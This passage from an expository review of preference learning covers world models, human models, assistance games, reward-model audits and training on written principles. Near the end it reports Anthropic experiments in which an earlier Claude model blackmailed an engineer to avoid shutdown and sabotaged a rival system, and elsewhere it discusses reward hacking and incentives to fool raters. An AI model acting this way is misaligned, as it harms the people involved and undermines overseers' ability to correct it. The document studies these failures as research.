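The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although customers of the one trained on immediate feedback would on average have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on tests of truthfulness and privacy unrelated to shopping.

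Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot an incentive to mislead people. The world model's prompt can leave out the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says changes how good a product is in the simulation. This removes the reward for false promises, but probably doesn't prevent every form of model exploitation, because the chatbot's advice still affects which product the customer buys. If the world model consistently overrated one brand, training would favour recommending that brand.

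The shopping tasks were also easy to simulate because the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues expect that advice with consequences over many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

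## Learning a model of the person

A world model that includes people has to predict what they will do, including how they will react to the system. Because people seldom state their preferences in full, the system also needs a model of how actions depend on preferences, so that it can infer what people want from what they do. In experiments with simulated drivers, a human model with false assumptions still led to good driving. The same kind of error can do more harm when it changes what the system infers about people's preferences.

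### Predicting how another driver will react

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* compares three kinds of learner on one driving task. Swamy and colleagues simulate a robot car in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it merges left in front of the driver, who then slows down to make room. Letting the driver pass first is safe, but the robot makes less progress.

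The simulated driver weighed five goals: keeping away from other cars, keeping to the middle of a lane, moving forward, driving smoothly and staying on the road. It planned five steps ahead and knew the robot's plan in advance.

The theory-of-mind learner assumed exactly this kind of driver and learned the weights of the five goals by inverse reinforcement learning. It could then work out the driver's best response to any robot plan, and it chose the plan that earned the robot the most reward given that response. The black-box learner planned the same way, but used a neural network to predict the driver's response from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The model-free learner, PPO, made no predictions about the driver.

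| Learner | Data about the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Drives near a robot moving at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
| Black box | The same drives | Never learned to merge in front |
| Black box | Its own encounters with the driver | Never learned to merge in front |
| Black box | Its own encounters, plus examples from the best possible policy | Roughly matched the theory of mind, with about ten times as much data |
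| PPO | Its own encounters with the driver | Did much worse, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The theory-of-mind and black-box learners were both first trained on data from a driver alone on the road. The theory-of-mind learner already assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake for a merging robot. The black-box learner had no data on how the driver reacted to other cars. It predicted that the driver would keep going, so the robot waited. Because the robot never tried to merge in front, it collected no examples of the driver making room that could have corrected this prediction.

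Unlike PPO, the other learners also planned while driving and had a model of how the cars moved, so PPO's poor result can't be attributed only to its lack of a human model.

Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in eight ways that made the theory of mind wrong. One driver could not see cars in its blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one swerved away as soon as the robot angled towards its lane. A fourth minded cars in its own lane more than cars alongside, a fifth could accelerate and turn only half as hard, and a sixth disliked having a car in its blind spot. A panicking driver went slowly and stopped at once if a car came within two lengths behind it. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

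The theory-of-mind learner did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, usually including examples from the best policy, the black box matched it in most cases but never did better. This was partly because wrong predictions sometimes produced better plans. The theory of mind predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than it really did, so the robot merged in front. The error in the prediction happened to make up for the robot's short planning horizon. Merging was a mistake over the few steps that the robot planned ahead, but it made the whole drive better because the robot got past the trucks sooner.

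The theory-of-mind model also tended to transfer better when Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. Several of the altered drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier. The theory-of-mind learner kept merging, while the black-box model made poor predictions about behaviour that was not in its training data.

These results depend heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and had to get the driver to change lanes. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so the researchers designed the merging task to make predictions matter more. They expect black-box models to usually perform better, given enough data of the right kind. All the drivers were simulated, so the study shows how the methods respond to certain errors in a human model, but not how large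 those errors would be with real drivers.

### Assistance games

The robot car had its own reward and needed to predict the driver only to earn it. An assistant has to predict the person and find out what the person wants at the same time. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows at the start. The assistant tries to maximize

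expected total of γᵗ⁻¹ × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ) over the steps t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here γ is the discount factor. The assistant can base its choices on everything that has happened so far but not on θ, so it has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour.

An assistance game gives the assistant a reason to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two things, and the reward is 1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average. If asking lowers the reward by 0.1, asking first earns 0.9. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also argue that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to fool the rater, because the reward depends on the person's real goal.

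Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person has a blueprint of a house and builds it block by block, while the assistant can see what the person does but not the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns 1 point, and incorrectly placing or breaking one loses 1 point.

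The researchers first tried PPO, training the assistant alongside a fixed model of a human builder. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, and a guess with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. The rewards also depended on the human model's actions, which made them noisy.

PPO did slightly better when Laidlaw and colleagues removed its memory, rewarded it only for its own blocks and gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own work could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from working so it could do the work itself.

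### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. An assistant in Minecraft is given the rules but not the person's next action or the house they want, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network gives a probability for each type of block that might belong at each position in the grid, and for each action the person might take next. As in AlphaZero, the network also suggests promising actions and estimates future reward.

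The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, simulates possible futures one at a time. In each simulated step, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

average result so far + c × suggested probability × √(visits to this situation) / (1 + times tried here)

The added term favours actions that the network suggests but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. The search then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and uses the game's rules to work out what happens. To estimate the reward, it averages over the possible goals. If the network gives an 80% probability that a wooden block belongs in a certain place, putting one there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the future reward, and the search uses this estimate to update the average result of every action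 that led there.

During training, AssistanceZero ran 100 such simulations before each action. It then trained the network to suggest the actions that the search had tried most often, and to predict the rewards, the person's actions and the house. The researchers could use the house as a training target because they had chosen it.

The table shows the results on houses that were not in the training data. The same kind of human model, trained to imitate people, played the person in every row.

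| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Standard PPO | 0.0% | 203 |
| Best version of PPO | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero, with no search after training | 27.3% | 158 |

AssistanceZero's advantage comes from predicting the goal and the person's actions and using those predictions to plan. PPO trained against the same human model, so having a simulated person to practise with does not explain the difference. Prediction alone was not enough, since PPO's best result did not improve when its network was also trained to predict the house. AssistanceZero did just as well with its search switched off after training, so its advantage did not come from spending more computation on each action. The comparison was not perfectly equal, however, because AssistanceZero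 trained on about 8.2 million steps of play and PPO on about 4.9 million.

### Choosing a human model

An assistant that works well with a simulated person may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human behavior. Two used reinforcement learning to build the house as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people who had built 18 houses, nine of them with a human assistant. One learned from the recordings of people building alone, one from those of people building with an assistant, and one from all the recordings. The other three used a method called piKL, which combined each imitation model with a search to choose actions that were both useful for building and typical of people.

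The table compares four of the models with real people. The prediction loss is the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the person's actual action), so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction loss, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
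| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were too good at the task and predicted real people's actions poorly. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. piKL predicted actions almost as accurately as the imitation model and built at close to human speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other human models, while those trained with the efficient builders did worst. Assuming that people act rationally therefore worked poorly in this task, unlike in the driving study, where the simulated driver did maximize a reward.

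Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people try AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with piKL. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation assistant and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. The imitation assistant had learned from simulated builders and then from recordings of an expert helping people. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

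Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the imitation assistant scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the other wrong ones.

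The study had no full RLHF baseline. The imitation assistant corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF, before any training on preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would find it hard to compare single actions, more than half of which are just movements. Raters could perhaps have compared longer clips, as in Christiano's 2017 experiments, although the second player would have complicated the training. The results show that an assistance game can work at this scale, but not that it works better than RLHF.

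Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chatbots could train in the same way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another model would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass tests that the user cannot see. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user had not noticed.

### Feedback that means something else

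In the Minecraft study, the researchers knew which house each person wanted, so they could check whether a human model predicted the right actions for that goal. Usually, nobody else knows a person's goal for certain, so an error in the human model can lead to a wrong conclusion about the goal.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take. A system that did not allow for this tendency might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. A system that assumed the student was impatient for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and then delete the draft so that the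 student could write it again.

Comparisons of clips can go wrong in the same way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two clips of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One ends just before a certain crash. In the other, the car escapes from a similar position with a scrape. The partial return model counts only the reward inside each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the first clip, though most would surely choose the escape.

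The regret model agrees with them because it also takes into account where a clip starts and ends. If each action has only one possible outcome,

regret = value of the first state − (reward during the clip + value of the last state)

The value of a state is the total future reward under the best possible behaviour. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip starts in safety, with a value of 0, and ends when a crash has become unavoidable, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome and ends in safety, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The regret model predicts that people will almost always choose the second clip, while the partial return model predicts that they will choose the first 73% of the time.

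If people judge by regret, an unlimited number of comparisons always contains enough information to find the best policies, but this is not always true if they judge by partial return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it goes through a door. Adding 2 points to every step's reward would not change how clips of equal length compare by partial return. But the robot would then gain 1 point per step, and the best policy would be to stay away from the door forever.

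To find out how real people judge, the researchers taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 workers. The regret model's average loss on new comparisons was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the two models is fairly small, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% instead of 54%.

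When comparisons were scarce, at about 18 to 90, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both always led to one. Much of the data in the larger sets came from pairs that the researchers had added to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random ones without those pairs.

The regret model has its own difficulties. It assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in fields they do not know well. It also assumes that they judge decisions by their quality and not by luck, so they would not approve of buying a lottery ticket just because it won. Computing regret is also slow, because it requires the best policy for each reward function the learner considers. The researchers used an approximation in the delivery game, but the reward there had only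 six features.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

One might hope that a system could learn people's preferences and their mistakes together if it watched them for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy:

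planner(reward) = policy

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A system that watches the person observes only the policy, and many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For example, someone who says they want to lose weight but eats cake every evening might value the cake more than losing weight, or might lack the self-control to act on their stated goal.

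| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Better health, and some cake | Sensibly, but with too much weight on immediate pleasure |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed rules that ignore wants |
| Reversed | The opposite of what the ordinary explanation gives | Always does the opposite of what would normally serve those wants |

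These explanations make identical predictions in every situation, so more observations cannot distinguish between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that scientific theories with identical predictions are equally good for prediction. But a system that helps people has to act on their preferences, and it would work against them if it accepted the reversed explanation.

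The damage could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Since every explanation determines the policy, none can be much simpler than the policy. The perfectly rational and indifferent explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest. The reversed explanation only adds minus signs to the ordinary one's planner and reward, so it is about as simple, and a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it.

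The ordinary explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and these judgements vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complicated, but the result about reversed preferences does not depend on this.

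They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Methods without an explicit reward model are also vulnerable to human mistakes. DPO and two-stage RLHF both assume that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. If people consistently chose the worse response to some kind of question, both methods would learn to produce it. Plain imitation does not need to separate what people want from their mistakes, but it copies the mistakes. The approval-seeking agent that Christiano proposed depends on the overseer's ratings being sound.

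The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published the reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer objected that the paper included no evidence from people, and that existing methods work well enough in practice even though they may not recover the true reward. Another thought the submitted proof relied on a strong, unjustified assumption about the complexity of the ordinary explanation. This reviewer found the reply convincing, but still saw little new in the theorem about large losses and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

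### Adding assumptions about people

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added other assumptions. Both of their methods assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also requires knowing what the person wants in some of the tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to rational, so its neural network first learns to plan like a rational agent and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

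They tested the methods on simulated people moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. The table shows how much reward a system could earn by planning with what it had inferred, averaged over 12 kinds of person.

| Human model | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed: perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed: rational with random mistakes | 80% |
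| Learned, with known goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is a practical example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. When the person was perfectly rational, the method without a rational starting point learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted, even though it predicted 72% of actions correctly on new grids, compared with 64% for the method that had one.

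The neural networks also planned imprecisely. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner that assumed near-rationality earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned models earned less than 90%. The exact planner beat the model with known goals for every simulated person who had biases but made no random mistakes. It often failed badly when the person did make random mistakes. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases from data was not yet practical and would require better neural planners. They recommended combining this learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

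In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a system loses when its model of the person is wrong. They simulated people with various biases and calculated what an ideal observer would infer from their actions. If the observer assumed that people were rational apart from random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

With the correct human model, however, biased people often revealed more about their preferences than rational ones did. In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way in all four cases, so an observer could do little better than guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This raised the typical probability that the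 observer gave to the correct preferences from about 25% to about 50%.

Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which is better but not by how much. If they sometimes pick the worse one, how often they do so also indicates the size of the gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The human model did not have to be exact. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave better results than assuming random mistakes. When the simulated person was short-sighted, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming random mistakes. Chan and colleagues did not test their method on real people, whose biases an observer would first have to identify. They suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot that expects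 this can learn more from them.

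## What can be inspected

A system that has drawn the wrong conclusion about what people want can behave well for a long time before the mistake matters. A common argument for explicit preference models is that they let developers look for such mistakes directly. It has three steps:

- Developers can query an explicit preference model separately from the policy.
- Its answers reveal what it has learned.
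- Developers can therefore find errors before those errors shape the system's behaviour.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, draw on the argument that goals are simpler than behaviour, which would make a reward easier to understand than a policy. They expect this gap to widen as systems become more capable, because policies will become more complicated while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now. Inspecting the reward can also help explain why a robot behaves badly, since watching the robot does not show whether it learned the wrong reward or failed to find a good policy for the right one.

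Few people dispute that developers can query a reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, list this as one advantage of explicit reward models over DPO and similar methods. It is less clear how much developers can learn from the scores, and whether they can learn it in time.

### Scoring every possible word

The most thorough audit of reward models so far is *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It covers ten publicly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

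Two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data gave quite different rankings. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. The Llama model gave its highest scores to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code, but the word "homosexuals" came second from last.

The researchers then compared the models with people. On a website called EloEverything, about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The table shows how some of the roughly 7,500 items ranked.

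| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Ignoring ties, a reward model and the website's users put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time on average, and two reward models agreed about 78% of the time. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so some disagreement is expected. Christian and colleagues suggest that minority groups rank low because the training data mentions them mostly in offensive responses, which raters rejected. A reward model could then learn to penalize the group's name.

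The audit also supports the claim that a reward model is easier to inspect than a policy. When the researchers instead looked at the word probabilities of fine-tuned language models, they mostly found common opening words such as "The" and "A", although a different prompt might have worked better.

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the disagreement to the language models from which developers build reward models. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed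 it, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. A reward model's answers therefore show what the network has learned, but some of that did not come from the people who made the comparisons.

Auditors also have to compare scores within a single prompt, because human comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt. In the 2025 audit, the best short phrase scored 9.4 as an answer to the "greatest thing" question and 4.6 for the "worst thing" question. That difference may come only from the constants, which do not affect the best policy for a chatbot.

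### Finding the reasons behind a score

A reward model is a neural network, often with billions of parameters, that outputs scores without explanations. Statistics can provide clues about what the scores reflect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between an ordinary reward model's scores and the length of the responses. But longer responses may contain more useful information, so the correlation alone does not show that the model rewards length.

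Editing the responses is a better test of an explanation. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read two responses and explain why a reward model scored one higher, for example because it broke the solution into steps. They then added that quality to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if adding the quality raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

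Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller language models were then trained with DPO to prefer explanations that had passed, but even the best of them reached only 41% to 48%. Some failures may have come from the edits, which another language model made. Even so, a plausible explanation of why a reward model prefers a response is more likely to be wrong than right.

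Other researchers build reward models that are easier to interpret. Oprea and Bâra gave theirs four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. Ten language models had scored below 0.74 at predicting people's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the extra inputs, the best reached 0.84. The reward still depends on the network's representation of the text, so these four inputs explain only part of it.

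*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks that representation down too. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward model then computes the reward from these features. For instance, one feature responds to discussions of privacy and respect, and another to calculations and programming. The features have no names, so GPT-4o reads the texts that activate each one and proposes a description, which can be wrong.

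### From a reward to behaviour

Even a correct account of a reward model may not predict what a policy will learn from it. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a game in which an agent moves around a small grid and earns a point for reaching a green block. They trained it on the true rewards, which should be easier to learn from than human comparisons. The learned function was almost perfectly accurate in that game.

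The researchers checked which pixels affected the reward function's output and began to suspect that it had learned a rule other than rewarding the agent for reaching the block. The agent hides the block when standing on it, so a function can get every reward right by giving a point whenever no block is visible. Tests with edited images confirmed that the function had learned this rule. It gave a point when the block was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing, and gave almost nothing when the agent reached one of two blocks on the grid.

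An agent trained on this reward function in a game with two blocks did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, although an auditor would surely reject the function for that game. Its scores were wrong, but it still gave slightly more for standing on a block than anywhere else. It would fail badly in a game with an object that deletes the blocks, because the agent would learn to go to that object.

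In tasks with many steps, very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, the best policy stays the same if the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes to

reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An inspection could therefore find large differences between two reward functions that make no difference to what the system does. It could also overlook a small one that matters, such as a swap between the best option and the second best.

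The policy can also fail when the reward is correct. Suppose a reward model correctly gives a robot a point for reaching its charger, and the charger is by the window in every training room. The robot may learn to go to the window instead. An audit of the reward model would find no error, but the robot would fail in a room where the charger is somewhere else.

An audit before training also has to find the errors that the policy will find. If one response in 1,000 is nonsense with a very high score, an auditor who reads 200 random responses will miss it 82% of the time. Scoring every possible answer avoids this problem, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. One reward model gave "LOVE" 4.6 points on its own and 9.0 when it was between the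 asterisks that mark bold text. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference means that people would choose the bold version 99% of the time.

Some errors can be corrected once someone has found them. From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six superficial qualities that one reward model seemed to favour, including padding, formal language and invented margins of error. They added these qualities to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses lower. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing what was wrong. The researchers tested only the reward model, so they did not show whether a policy trained on it would behave better.

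### Inspecting a policy without a reward model

Christian and colleagues (2025) regard the loss of an inspectable reward model as a drawback of DPO. But anyone with a DPO policy and its reference can compute an implicit reward from them, and the 2026 follow-up developed a way to audit one. The difference between two models' log-probabilities is hard to use directly, because it can be enormous for junk that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p under the first model and q under the second:

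score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the unweighted difference is 6.9 but the weighted score is only about 0.000003. If it rises from 10% to 30%, the difference is 1.1 and the weighted score is 0.22. To test the weighted score, the researchers trained a Gemma model to use ten words about authority more often. The score recovered these words better than the alternatives.

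They then treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. This matches what the explicit reward models had shown. However, the weighting hides preferences about anything that neither model is likely to write. Implicit rewards are also more sensitive to exact wording than explicit ones, so an auditor would need to try several phrasings of each answer.

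*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original model on ordinary web text and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often made more likely. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may become slightly more likely to write "cake" even in unrelated text. In models where researchers had planted hidden biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone having to guess what to look for. It can find only what training changed, so it would miss a bias that the original model already had.

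Researchers can also look inside the policy. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains simple predictors, called probes, on a fine-tuned model's internal activity to estimate the feedback a response would have received. Comparing these estimates with the actual feedback shows how accurately the model has learned that feedback. This check is also useful for policies trained with a reward model, since they may have learned something other than what the reward model rewards.

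The two approaches also differ only in degree in how they can be inspected. Developers can inspect a separate reward model before they train the policy. With DPO, they have to train the policy before they can inspect it, and retrain it if they find a problem, but they can still do this before anyone uses the system.

### Reading the preference data

Both approaches learn from comparisons, which developers can inspect before training on them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) inspected seven public datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 ways the paired responses in each dataset tended to differ, and a language model to describe each difference. Then they estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for its length.

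On average, these readable features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance at predicting people's choices. The researchers also checked the features against reasons that some raters had written down. In 60% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The most worrying result was that refusing a request on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest examples and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. Developers using DPO could correct the same votes, but the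 researchers did not test whether that would make a policy safer.

Raters for another dataset, collected by Anthropic, had the opposite preference and favoured refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers who mix the two datasets train on contradictory preferences.

The features still need interpretation. In a third dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model or a DPO policy trained on this data might learn to avoid only irrelevant mentions of sustainability, or it might learn to avoid the subject even where it matters. Inspecting the data can't determine which it will learn.

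Comparisons also cannot reveal a preference about something that never differs between the two answers. If both answers in every pair give secular advice, nobody can learn from the comparisons whether people would have preferred religious advice. Movva and colleagues point out that developers can check for this lack of variation before paying anyone to compare the answers.

### Preferences written in words

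*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns comparisons into a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices, and the method merges similar ones and tests those that remain. The final list is evaluated by how often a language model that follows it makes the same choices as the original raters.

Different principles can pass this test equally well. If the more detailed answer in each pair is nearly always the longer one, "choose the more detailed answer" and "choose the longer answer" will reproduce almost the same choices. A policy trained on the second could learn to pad its answers.

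Developers can also write the grading criteria themselves in a list called a rubric, often with points for each criterion, which a language model can apply as a judge. A rubric for medical questions might give two points for naming the likely cause and one for saying when to see a doctor. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning could read it and notice that it gives no points for asking about allergies, an omission nobody could find by looking at a reward model's parameters.

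The rubric does not show how the judge will apply it. The judge is a neural network too, and may give higher marks to confident or well-formatted answers even though no criterion mentions confidence or formatting. A policy can also meet a criterion in a way the rubric's author did not intend. For example, if the rubric rewards admitting uncertainty, the policy may learn to attach an invented margin of error to everything.

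### Training a policy on written principles

Developers can also skip the judge and train the policy on text about how it should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with its Claude models. In tests based on fictional dilemmas, an earlier model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival system's work.

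Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because its ratings were unreliable in such situations. When the researchers instead used new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI's actions were equally acceptable in both sets, so the explanations seem to have caused the larger drop.

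A dataset less like the test worked better still. Its examples show a user facing an ethical dilemma and Claude giving advice that follows its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The advice dataset also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The most important step in producing the advice was the one in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and revised the answer. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 times as high.

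In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail.

Anyone can read a constitution and learn what its writers want, which is hard to do from thousands of comparisons. But editing the constitution does not change a policy already trained on it, while a judge applies an edited rubric immediately.

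Reading the constitution also does not show how fully the model has adopted it. Kutasov and colleagues were concerned that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that remembered it better also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach recitation. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

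Developers still have to test a model to find out how it behaves, and training can make the tests less informative. Training on examples that closely resembled the test dilemmas lowered the measured rate of misaligned behaviour but did not improve results on separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the original test would have concluded the problem was nearly solved.

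## Combining the approaches

Developers can use an explicit reward model and direct policy learning together. For example, a reward model can label new responses for DPO, or supply scores that the policy learns to match. A system can also plan with a learned model during training and then act without it. A policy trained in these ways can learn more from the same comparisons than one trained with DPO alone, but it can also learn the reward model's mistakes.

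### Labelling new responses for DPO

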